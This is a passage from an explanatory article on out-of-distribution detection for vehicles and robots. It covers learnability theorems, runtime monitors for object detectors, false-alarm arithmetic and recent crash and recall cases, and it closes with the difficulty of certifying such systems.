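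Estimation errors may also be part of the cause. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an argument by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath that very small errors in the estimated density can make detection fail, even when familiar and unfamiliar images do not overlap. A better model might reduce those errors, but it would still lack $p_U$.

### When no algorithm can succeed

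Experiments can show only that particular methods fail, but Fang and colleagues asked when any algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar data from familiar examples alone. They define a domain $D$ as a familiar distribution, an unfamiliar distribution and the proportion in which the two are mixed at test time. The algorithm $A$ receives a set $S$ of $n$ labelled familiar examples and picks a rule from a set $H$. The rule labels each input with a known class or as "unfamiliar".

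The risk $R_D(h)$ is the average loss of rule $h$ on the test mixture. The task is learnable for a collection of domains if one algorithm satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_S\!\left[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in H} R_D(h)\right] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0,$$

for every domain in the collection. With enough familiar data, the algorithm must come close to the best available rule, whichever domain it faces.

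The examples contain no information about the share $\alpha$ of unfamiliar inputs, so Fang and colleagues mostly study collections in which it can take any value from 0 up to 1. Let $R^{\text{in}}$ and $R^{\text{out}}$ be the risks on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Learning is then possible only if

$$\inf_{h} \left[(1-\alpha)R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha R^{\text{out}}(h)\right] = (1-\alpha)\inf_{h} R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_{h} R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

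for every domain and every $\alpha$. The best result on the mixture must be as good as if one could choose the best rule for familiar inputs and the best rule for unfamiliar inputs separately.

Overlap breaks this condition. Suppose "horse" is the only known class, and half of all horse images and half of all camel images show the same distant brown shape. Accepting everything gives no errors on horses, and rejecting everything gives none on camels, so the right side is zero. With equal numbers of horses and camels, any single rule gets at least 25% of the images wrong. Whether to accept the brown shape also depends on $\alpha$. A rule should accept it if camels are rare and reject it if they are common, but photographs of horses do not show how common camels will be.

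Rankings have the same problem, so AUROC doesn't avoid it even though it needs no threshold. One of Fang and colleagues' impossibility theorems uses a single familiar distribution and two possible unfamiliar ones. For example, half of familiar images might look like $a$ and half like $b$, while unfamiliar images all look like $a$ in one case and all look like $b$ in the other.

| Ranking by familiarity | AUROC if unfamiliar images look like $a$ | AUROC if they look like $b$ |
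|---|---|---|
| $a$ below $b$ | 75% | 25% |
| Tied | 50% | 50% |
| $b$ below $a$ | 25% | 75% |

The best possible AUROC is 75% in either world. But the training data are identical in both, so the algorithm's ranking cannot depend on which world it is in. Any ranking has an average AUROC of 50% over the two worlds, and adding more photographs of familiar objects does not raise that average.

These examples require some unfamiliar images to look exactly like familiar ones. Fang and colleagues also proved that learning can be impossible without such overlap. Their result applies to sets of rules with a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many points the rules can label in every possible way. It assumes that any input could be rejected and that there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept. A finite VC dimension guarantees that learning is possible in ordinary classification, but not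 in this setting.

When familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap, the fully connected networks studied can learn to tell them apart only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition because pixels take a limited number of values, but there are so many possible images that this offers no practical assurance.

### Giving up a fixed number of examples

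These results require one bound $\epsilon(n)$ to hold for every domain. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) examined what happens without this requirement.

Under uniform learnability, the developer chooses a permitted excess risk $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. A number $N(\epsilon, \delta)$, known in advance, limits how many examples the algorithm needs in any domain of the collection. Non-uniform learnability drops this common limit, so some domains may need far more examples than others. The developer still chooses $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, and the algorithm must still stop with probability 1.

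A simplified version of one of their constructions shows the difference. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of picture, of which one is unfamiliar and the other 999 are familiar and equally common. After 499 examples, the algorithm has seen at most 499 kinds. If it accepts the unseen kinds, it misses the unfamiliar one, but if it rejects them, it raises a false alarm on at least half of the familiar pictures. Any larger fixed number of examples has the same problem, because a domain could have still more kinds.

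An algorithm that can keep collecting examples does better. It collects until almost every new picture is of a kind it has already seen, then accepts only those kinds. It never accepts the unfamiliar kind, and it rejects few familiar pictures. Reducing those rejections to about 5% of familiar pictures takes roughly 3,000 examples when there are 1,000 kinds and 3 million when there are a million.

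The next table summarises the main results. "Bounded" means that the familiar data lie in a region whose maximum size is known.

| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar data | Non-uniform | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Impossible in general | Impossible in general |
| Separated by more than a known distance | Possible | Possible if bounded |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities changes smoothly, within known limits | Possible | Possible if bounded |
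| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex (no dents or holes) | Impossible in general in two or more dimensions | Impossible in general in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, convex region and a familiar density | Possible | Impossible in general, even if bounded |

The weaker guarantee is therefore achievable in several cases where the stronger one is impossible. It remains impossible if the only assumption is that familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap. In that case, no algorithm can keep the expected risk below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in every domain. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, this limit is 9%, while accepting every input gives a risk of 10%.

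If unfamiliar inputs are always more than a distance $\tau$ from familiar ones, a simple algorithm can safely accept everything within $\tau$ of a training example. This is close to a nearest-neighbour score with threshold $\tau$. As training examples accumulate, the accepted regions cover more of the familiar data, so false alarms fall while misses stay at zero.

The number of examples needed can still be impractical. If familiar features spread evenly over ten independent directions, and each example covers a tenth of the range in every direction, the developer needs about ten billion examples to cover the whole space. Real features are probably less spread out. A more basic problem is that the developer has to know $\tau$ without having seen the unfamiliar objects.

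Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data have helpful properties like these. The theory also assumes the worst domain in the collection, while benchmarks measure a few particular cases. This explanation is plausible, but Garov and Chaudhuri leave open how closely their algorithms resemble the methods in use.

### Practical ways around the argument

Broad pretraining can teach a network more than what separates the known classes. DINOv2, for example, learned from a very large image collection without class labels. In Li and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-OOD, maximum softmax probability had an FPR95 of 77.4% with an ordinary ResNet-50 and 56.2% with the largest DINOv2 network. That is a clear improvement, but the system with DINOv2 still accepted more than half of the unfamiliar images.

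Some gains from pretraining arise because the network has already seen the "unfamiliar" objects. Among 54 networks, those pretrained on ImageNet-21K had much higher AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from that larger collection. Their accuracy on familiar classes hardly differed from that of similar networks without this pretraining. A monitor may legitimately use such knowledge, but it is then no longer learning from familiar data alone, and its test results are weaker evidence of how well it handles objects absent from the pretraining images.

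Taking features from earlier layers challenges a narrower version of the same premise, that the score can use only features that separate the classes. PLUM got better results with backbone features, which suggests that a network can compute other information and discard it near the end. Li and colleagues' main experiments do not rule this out, because they used the layer just before the class outputs. However, using earlier layers does not solve the problem of irrelevant features, because the score must still weight features without knowing what objects will appear.

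Restricting the range of unfamiliar objects removes the other premise, that an unfamiliar object may share the features of a known class. If a warehouse robot can encounter only a few kinds of unfamiliar object, its developers can check whether the detector's features separate them from the known classes, or train the detector on examples of them. They can then measure the required separation distance.

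The restriction on unfamiliar objects has to be accurate. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unfamiliar" class. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. Training with outliers generally faces the same difficulty. Li and colleagues consider it unrealistic to obtain a representative set of examples for autonomous driving, where the unfamiliar object may be different each time.

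## From a warning to a safe action in vehicles and robots

A warning about an unfamiliar object prevents a collision only if the vehicle changes its movement in time, so a correct warning can be useless if any later step fails. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and its detector labels a camel ahead as a horse. The OOD score has to cross a threshold to raise a flag. A filter then compares the flags over several frames, so that one odd frame doesn't trigger the brakes. The planner, the program that chooses the car's path and speed, has to account for the flag when planning the next few seconds. If it finds no safe path, a fallback takes over, such as a controlled stop or a call to a human operator.

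### False alarms at ten frames a second

A conformal threshold can limit false alarms to 5% of familiar detections. But with 20 familiar objects in view and 10 frames a second, the monitor checks 200 familiar detections every second and wrongly flags about 10 of them, which is too many for a car to brake at every flag.

The usual way to reduce false alarms is to wait for confirmation, for example by acting only if the same object is flagged in five frames in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, the probability of five flags in a row for a familiar object would be 0.05⁵, or about 0.0000003, and the car would have one false alarm every four or five hours. At 15 m/s, the car travels 7.5 metres during the half-second wait. It needs 16 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s², so waiting increases the total stopping distance by almost half.

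Errors in successive frames are correlated, however, because frames a tenth of a second apart show almost the same view. Suppose the monitor still flags 5% of familiar detections, but an object flagged in one frame has a 90% chance of being flagged in the next. About one new run of flags then starts every second, and 0.9⁴, or 66%, of these runs last at least five frames, so the car gets about two false alarms every three seconds.

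Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, found the same dependence in images from landing aircraft. Images of the same runway were so alike that a random split would have put near-copies of training images into the validation set, so the researchers kept all images of each runway on one side of the split.

Filtering also removes correct warnings. If the monitor flags the camel in 60% of frames, with each frame independent of the others, a rule that needs five flags in a row would catch it only 8% of the time. A rule that needs three flags out of five would catch it 68% of the time but let more false alarms through. Neither rule helps when the detector ignores the camel, and a detector that ignores it in one frame will probably ignore it in the next.

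The planner can discard many false alarms by checking where the object is. For example, it can ignore a flag on a van parked behind a fence. Most of the remaining flags will still be false. Suppose one object in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 60% of unfamiliar objects and 5% of familiar ones. Then 100,000 objects produce 60 correct flags and 4,995 false ones, so a flagged object has only a 1.2% chance of being unfamiliar.

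### Three kinds of runtime monitor

A runtime monitor watches a model in operation and warns when its output should not be trusted. Dario and colleagues distinguish three kinds. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the system has left the conditions in which it is specified to work. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks whether the input differs from the training data. An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checks for signs that the model's answer is wrong. Under this scheme, SAFE, VOS and the Mahalanobis distance are OMS monitors because they use the detector's own features or outputs.

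Developers can often estimate how well an ODD check works because it relies on explicit rules. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a component designed for use in Germany. If half of all out-of-scope uses occur abroad, and a position check catches 99% of those, the check catches 49.5% of all out-of-scope uses. The same paper argues that for learned monitors, developers can measure the false alarm rate but not the absolute detection rate, because they have no representative sample of out-of-scope inputs.

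Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind on a small YOLOv5 detector that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They trained the detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways.

- The ODD monitor used the aircraft's position and attitude. It rejected images from outside a specified approach cone, for example those taken more than 3 nautical miles from the runway or with the aircraft rolled by more than 10 degrees.
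- The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejected the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images.
- The OMS monitor recorded the ranges of the detector's raw outputs for correct training detections and rejected outputs that fell outside them.

The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a false box. A correct box needed an IoU of at least 0.7. All but the last column of the table are percentages of all test images. The last column, calculated from the others, is the error rate among the images the monitors accepted.

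| Monitors | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct results rejected | Error rate after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors cut accepted errors from 20.2% to 10.5% of all images, but they also rejected correct results on 31.1% of all images, or about 39% of those the detector got right. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have cut accepted errors by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 9.7 for the monitors, so most of the reduction came from accepting fewer images. Of the outputs that passed all three monitors, 17.7% were still wrong.

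About 38% of the images the OMS monitor rejected involved detector errors, compared with 22% for the ODD monitor and 21% for the OOD monitor. This comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to keep the system within its specified conditions even when the detector works outside them.

The monitors ranked differently when Dario and colleagues corrupted the images. With light noise, the detector was wrong on 31.9% of all images. The OOD monitor caught all of these errors, but only by rejecting almost every image, including nearly all of those the detector got right (67.9% of all images, out of 68.1%). The OMS monitor caught errors on 3.9% of all images. With a medium blur like frosted glass, the detector was wrong on 38.6% of all images and the OOD monitor caught errors on only 6.0%, probably because this blur changes the four measured properties less.

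Dario and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of monitor complement each other, and that the share of usable outputs is still too low for safety-critical systems. The second conclusion has stronger support. The test used simple monitors, synthetic images and a single class, so it provides little evidence about unfamiliar objects.

A monitor can also examine what a network has recognised internally. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), guidance from the European aviation regulator lists the input, the output and this "situation representation" as targets for monitoring. The paper proposes discarding a prediction if the features the network normally relies on are missing from its internal representation, even when the image looks ordinary and the output is confident. It calls such cases "out-of-model-scope", although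 the term originally referred to wrong answers, whatever their cause.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

That original definition comes from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. A model's scope is the set of inputs on which it is correct:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ the true one. An ideal monitor would reject everything outside $D_f$ and accept everything inside it. Whether an input resembles the training data would not matter.

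Detecting unfamiliar images differs from detecting a classifier's errors. When CIFAR-10 images were made artificially brighter, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at the first level of brightening. A monitor that rejected every image brightened to that level would discard about four correct answers for each error it caught. A monitor that accepted every original would miss the 6.3% that the classifier got wrong.

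To measure the effect, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD monitor by using the known origin of each image. They tested it with two network architectures and 27 sets of unfamiliar images, which involved new classes, changes in appearance or deliberate attacks. With new classes, the monitor usually missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, all of them on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images showed known classes in altered form.

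The share of errors missed depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, and 7% is probably far too low an estimate for road driving. Suppose a detector makes 10,000 detections on familiar objects, 500 of them wrong, and 100 on unfamiliar objects, all wrong. A perfect monitor for unfamiliar objects would catch 100 of the 600 errors and miss the other 500, or 83%. Guérin and colleagues also tested only image classifiers, so their figures leave out objects that a detector fails to detect.

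Judging monitors by the errors they catch suits their purpose better, but it still counts harmless and dangerous errors equally. It is also a poor measure of how monitors handle rare objects when most errors in the test are ordinary mistakes. Developers therefore need separate results for unfamiliar objects and for errors on familiar ones.

They found that when a monitor learns the normal range of features from training images, it works better if it leaves out the images the model misclassified, because these stretch the range. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% with no loss of precision. Dario and colleagues also excluded misclassified images for their OMS monitor.

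### Slowing down, looking again and asking a person

Since most flags are false, the response has to depend on what it costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the danger is real, $C_{\text{hit}}$ the cost of doing nothing when it is, and $C_{\text{act}}$ the cost of an unnecessary response. If the response would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{act}}}{C_{\text{act}} + C_{\text{hit}}}.$$

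If a collision is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary emergency stop, the car should make an emergency stop only when $p$, the chance that the flag is right, is above 2%. A 1.2% chance is too low. Slowing gently for no reason might be only a tenth as bad as an unnecessary emergency stop. In that case, the car should slow when $p$ is above 0.2%, provided that slowing is enough to avoid the collision.

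Slowing also gives the car more time and space. At 10 metres per second, it needs 7 metres to stop instead of 16, and it travels less distance during each additional frame.

The car can use that time to check again, preferably with a different sensor. If a lidar check also flags 60% of unfamiliar objects and 5% of familiar ones, and its errors are independent of the camera's, a second flag raises the probability that the object is unfamiliar from 1.2% to about 13%. Another frame from the same camera would add much less information, because it tends to repeat the same mistake. A robot arm can get a more informative image by moving its camera to another side of the object.

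A planner can widen the margin around an object whose position or type is uncertain, but only where there is room. A car 2 metres wide driving through a 3.5-metre gap can leave 0.75 metres on each side. If the planner required 1 metre on each side, the car would not fit and would have to stop.

Asking a person for help often takes too long to prevent a collision. If a remote operator needs 10 seconds to understand the scene, a car moving at 15 metres per second will travel 150 metres before the operator answers. Remote help is therefore more useful once the vehicle has stopped. A warehouse robot or a robot arm can usually stop before asking for help, since waiting rarely creates a new danger.

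The same choices arise with learned manipulation policies, networks that turn camera images into arm movements. Their failures often develop over many steps. A gripper may close beside a cup, lift nothing and continue to the shelf, even though no single image looks unfamiliar. A monitor can score each step and pause the arm when the score crosses a limit, but false alarms add up over a run. If each step in a successful run has an independent 1% chance of crossing the limit, about 87% of successful 200-step runs will trigger at least one false alarm.

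A developer can avoid this by calibrating on the highest score in each successful run, as with whole drives. This limits the share of successful runs with a false alarm. The detection rate is harder to establish because failures on a real arm are slow to collect. A monitor that catches 8 of 10 failures could have a true detection rate between about 44% and 97%, at 95% confidence.

### Tempe: an object whose class kept changing

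On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The automated driving system was in control, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

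| Seconds before impact | Assigned class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
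| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane |

The sensors first detected the woman when the car was about 110 metres away. Even with the system's limits on braking, the car could have stopped in roughly 41 metres. But whenever the software changed the class it had assigned to her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore repeatedly treated her as a new object, although she was walking steadily across the road.

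The system had a label for unknown objects, "other", but the label made the prediction worse because the software assigned such objects no goal and assumed they would stay where they were. Labelling an object as unknown helps only if the planner allows for the object to move. The pedestrian was a familiar object that the system mislabelled, but the same could have happened to an unfamiliar one, such as a camel crossing the road.

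The next failure was a one-second delay in braking, which Uber had added because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. When the system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second to verify the hazard or let the operator take over. At 43 mph, the car covered about 19 metres during the delay, and the system did not alert the operator when it began.

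After the one-second delay, the software still did not brake hard, because it was designed to do so only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Instead, it planned a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. Immediate braking within the system's limits would have slowed the car by only about 8 mph in 1.2 seconds, so the earlier failure to predict her path mattered more than the delay.

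The operator, who was the last fallback, was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators as contributing factors. The NTSB also criticised Uber for switching off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and removed the braking delay. In Uber's simulation, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

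### Smoke and floodwater

Two recalls in 2026 concerned road conditions that could affect the whole scene. Object detectors, which draw boxes around separate objects, are poorly suited to detecting these hazards.

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into an active fire scene. Heavy smoke hid the scene, and emergency crews had not yet closed it off with cones. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the vehicle braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed under the guidance of a remote worker. Nobody was injured. Zoox recalled the software on all 105 vehicles because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, and released an update on 15 July.

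The first link failed here because the system did not recognise the smoke in time for the planner to avoid the scene. Stopping and asking a person worked, but by then the vehicle was already somewhere it should not have been. Zoox said it had experienced no other event of this kind, but Reuters reported in *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) that, a week before the recall, the top US road safety official had described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency workers.

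Waymo's recall came from a failure at a later step, the response to a detected hazard. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty robotaxis reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the vehicle detected potentially impassable water and drove on at reduced speed. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reported that the flood swept the vehicle into a creek. Another empty Waymo had become stranded in floodwater earlier that month.

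The system detected the hazard correctly but responded too weakly. Slowing is a sensible first response to an uncertain hazard because it leaves time for a closer look, but it becomes dangerous if the vehicle enters the hazard before the system has decided whether to stop. A better OOD score would not have fixed this, because the software had already received an adequate warning.

Waymo's interim remedy for all 3,791 recalled vehicles restricted their operational design domain, the conditions in which they may drive. It used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads at times and places with an elevated flood risk. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, confirmed the recall in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May. Restricting operation reduces how often a vehicle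 has to assess water on the road, but it depends on forecasts and maps that identify the risk in advance.

Stopping can also cause problems. During a storm in San Francisco on 18 November 2026, a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Several robotaxis caused traffic jams that day, and the company paused its service in the city (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo vehicles had also stopped in traffic and caused gridlock there during power cuts the previous December (IBTimes UK, *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*).

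One stopped car is a small obstruction, but cars that run the same software in the same storm are likely to stop at the same time. Their fallbacks are therefore correlated, as a camera's successive frames are, so testing a single vehicle will not show how many streets a fleet can block at once.

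## Why out-of-distribution detection is hard to certify

Investigators examined the Uber, Zoox and Waymo vehicles after something had gone wrong, but certification requires a regulator or independent assessor to decide beforehand whether a system is safe enough to use. The assessor needs a stated requirement, evidence that the system meets it, and reason to believe the evidence will apply in real use.

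A car's brakes might be required to stop it from 100 km/h within 40 metres. Test drivers can measure the stopping distance, and well-understood physics gives reason to expect the same result on a public road. An OOD detector is much harder to assess because it has to react to things its developers did not anticipate.

Developers usually present their evidence in a safety case, which Hodge and colleagues describe as documented evidence with a structured chain of arguments. The argument runs from the whole vehicle down to its parts. If the vehicle must not hit large objects in its lane, its perception system must report them in time to stop, and the OOD detector must flag those that the object detector mislabels. A requirement for "a robust OOD detector" gives developers no target. Hodge and colleagues want measurable requirements, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a given detection rate.

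They also warn against treating such a figure as a measure of safety, because a component that is right 99% of the time can still cause serious accidents in the remaining 1%. Hodge and colleagues also found that very few papers report running times, and even fewer consider the worst case, so it is often unclear whether a warning would come in time.

The usual checks on software help little here. Testers normally measure whether their tests have run every part of a program. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every neuron in a network takes some part in processing every input, so a single test, such as one photograph of an empty road, can give 100% coverage. Testers also cannot trace an individual weight to a written requirement, as they can with a line of code.

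### Outside the domain, or inside it but never learned

A vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it is specified for. For a delivery vehicle, these might be the streets of one city, in daylight, without snow, at up to 50 km/h. The safety case applies only within these limits.

An input can be unfamiliar to the network and still lie inside the ODD. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector for the European market.

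| Where the problem lies | Example |
|---|---|
| Outside the ODD | A Chinese traffic sign |
| Inside the ODD, but with too little training data | A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images |
| Inside the ODD, but missed in training | A sign that the network failed to learn because developers tuned it for the best overall score |

A camel that has escaped from a circus belongs in the second row. The street, light and speed are all within the delivery vehicle's limits, so a check of position and weather would find nothing wrong. The developers cannot excuse a collision by saying that the training images contained no camels, because the safety case covers the whole ODD.

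Developers could write "no large animals on the road" into the operational design domain (ODD). The vehicle would then need to detect when a large animal was on the road, which is the problem the out-of-distribution (OOD) detector was supposed to solve.

Dario and colleagues describe a more general difficulty, which is that developers often use machine learning precisely because they cannot fully specify what the system will see. They can set limits on position, speed or weather, but those limits do not translate directly into limits on images. In landing systems, they can be partly translated, because the aircraft's position determines where the runway should appear. No similar calculation predicts what an unfamiliar object on a street will look like.

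Guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, nevertheless requires evidence that covers the complete ODD. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) write that existing methods have difficulty providing this evidence when the ODD has many parameters. Ten conditions, such as rain, sun angle and traffic density, with five levels each, give about 9.8 million combinations, and an eleventh would multiply that number by five. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes formal processes for specifying an ODD, which can make the stated conditions clearer and easier to check but do not cover conditions that nobody thought to list.

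### The miss rate depends on which objects appear

Suppose a monitor misses 10% of large animals and 60% of fallen cargo. In a region where 80% of unfamiliar objects are animals and the rest are cargo, it misses 20% of unfamiliar objects overall. In a region where those shares are reversed, it misses 50%. The monitor would therefore meet a requirement to miss no more than 25% in the first region but fail it in the second.

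Hodge and colleagues note that a detector's measured performance depends heavily on the unfamiliar examples chosen for the test, and that there is no standard set of metrics for autonomous systems. There is also no agreed distribution of unfamiliar objects to determine which performance figure to use. In theory, too, no algorithm can guarantee good detection from familiar data alone without further assumptions. A conformal threshold can limit false alarms but not misses, which certifiers care about at least as much.

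Developers can reduce the problem by narrowing the domain. The operator of a fenced warehouse controls what comes in and can list the objects that a robot might meet. If the robot misses at most 10% of each kind of object on the list, it misses at most 10% of them overall, in whatever proportions they appear.

A requirement can also describe physical properties instead of classes. For example, a vehicle might have to react to any solid object in its lane that is more than 20 centimetres high. This covers camels, ladders and mattresses without naming them. Testers still have to choose which shapes and materials to test, because a lidar that detects a wooden crate may miss a sheet of glass.

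Hodge and colleagues point out that narrowing a system's domain makes the system less useful. The system also has to stay inside that domain. This approach suits warehouses, mines and perhaps fixed bus routes. It helps much less on public roads, where the operator cannot control what other vehicles drop or which animals cross.

### Thirty million hours without a failure

Testers also have to show that dangerous failures are rare. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

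$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 hours without a failure, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 hours. To show that it is below one in 10 million hours, testers need 30 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would need more than eight years to drive that long. If one failure occurred, testers would need about 47 million hours in total.

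The same formula applies to encounters with unfamiliar objects. If a monitor flags the object in all 300 encounters, its miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. The encounters have to be separate, because frames of the same object are correlated.

Developers can avoid most of this driving by splitting the failure into steps and testing each one. Suppose a vehicle meets an unfamiliar object in its path once in 1,000 hours. The detector fails to report 1 in 100 of these objects, and the monitor fails to warn about 1 in 100. The rate of unnoticed objects is then

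$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} \text{ per hour}.$$

About 3,000 hours of driving without an encounter would support the first figure. Three hundred staged encounters on a test track with no misses by either component would support the other two. If each figure holds with 95% confidence, all three hold together with at least 85% confidence.

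This is a sensible way to organise the evidence, and it makes an impossible test programme manageable. But the staged objects have to represent those on the road, whose distribution is still unknown. Multiplying the failure probabilities is also valid only if the monitor's failures are independent of the detector's.

### When the detector and the monitor fail together

If the detector and the monitor each miss 1 in 100 objects independently, they will both miss the same object 1 time in 10,000. If their misses share a cause, such as a dirty camera, they can both miss up to 1 in 100. At that rate, the calculation above would give one unnoticed object every 100,000 hours instead of one every 10 million.

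Even a small shared cause accounts for most of the objects that both components miss. If only a tenth of each component's misses come from a common cause and the rest are independent, both miss about 1 in 925 objects, 11 times as many as if all their misses were independent.

Many of the scores for unfamiliar objects are likely to fail for the same reasons as the detector they monitor. SAFE and PLUM use features from the detector's own backbone, so if the backbone represents a zebra almost exactly like a horse, both the detector and the monitor go wrong. Hodge and colleagues distinguish filters, which are part of the monitored model, from wrappers, which use a second algorithm. They describe filters as efficient but tightly coupled to the model's performance. A wrapper can provide an independent check, although a separate network trained on the same images may still make the same mistakes.

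A monitor is more plausibly independent of the detector if it uses a different sensor. For example, darkness or an unusual coat of fur affects a lidar differently from a camera. But smoke, fog, a power failure, miscalibrated sensor positions, or a planner that discards both warnings can still make both ineffective at once.

Testers can check for shared causes of failure by presenting the same objects to both components under bad conditions and counting joint failures, but confirming near-independence this way takes many trials. Showing directly that the components fail together on fewer than 1 in 10,000 objects takes 30,000 encounters without a joint failure, compared with 300 for each component alone. The argument for independence therefore has to rest partly on engineering knowledge of how the sensors work, which is much stronger for a camera and a lidar than for two neural networks that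 process the same image.

### Evidence that expires with an update

A test result applies only to the tested version of the detector. Retraining the detector changes its features, so a monitor calibrated on the old features may score the same object differently. Even an unchanged network can behave differently on new hardware. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that under EASA's guidance, a change to the hardware or software that runs a network requires an analysis of which evidence developers must renew.

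Frequent updates leave little time to gather evidence. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day collects 280,000 hours in four weeks. If none of them fails, this shows that the failure rate is below about one in 93,000 hours. Releasing a new version every four weeks would restart the count each time, at less than a hundredth of the 30 million hours.

Developers can replay recorded drives through a new version of the software to check that it still finds the objects the old one found. Replay is fast and catches many regressions. It cannot fully test a change in how the car drives, because the other road users in a recording do not react when the new version brakes earlier.

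The surroundings change too, for example when a city introduces a new kind of delivery robot. Hodge and colleagues say that after a lasting shift in the data, developers have to start over, revising the ODD and the safety case and probably retraining the model. Monitoring has to cover sudden changes, such as lights failing in a warehouse, and slow ones, such as plants growing around a farm robot.

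Staged release limits the harm while evidence accumulates. A developer might start with ten supervised vehicles, move to a hundred after 3,000 hours without a failure, and stop as soon as a failure occurs. A common fault would appear while few vehicles had it. Staged release protects much less against rare faults, since the fleet may grow large before a rare fault first appears.

Field monitoring also counts only the failures that someone notices. If the detector misses a camel at the roadside and the car passes safely, the log records an empty roadside. A second sensor, a complaint or a collision may reveal the miss. An absence of reported failures is therefore weaker evidence than a test in which the objects present are known, and developers should not apply the $3/n$ formula to it as if every hour had been checked.

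### Assessing the vehicle instead of the monitor

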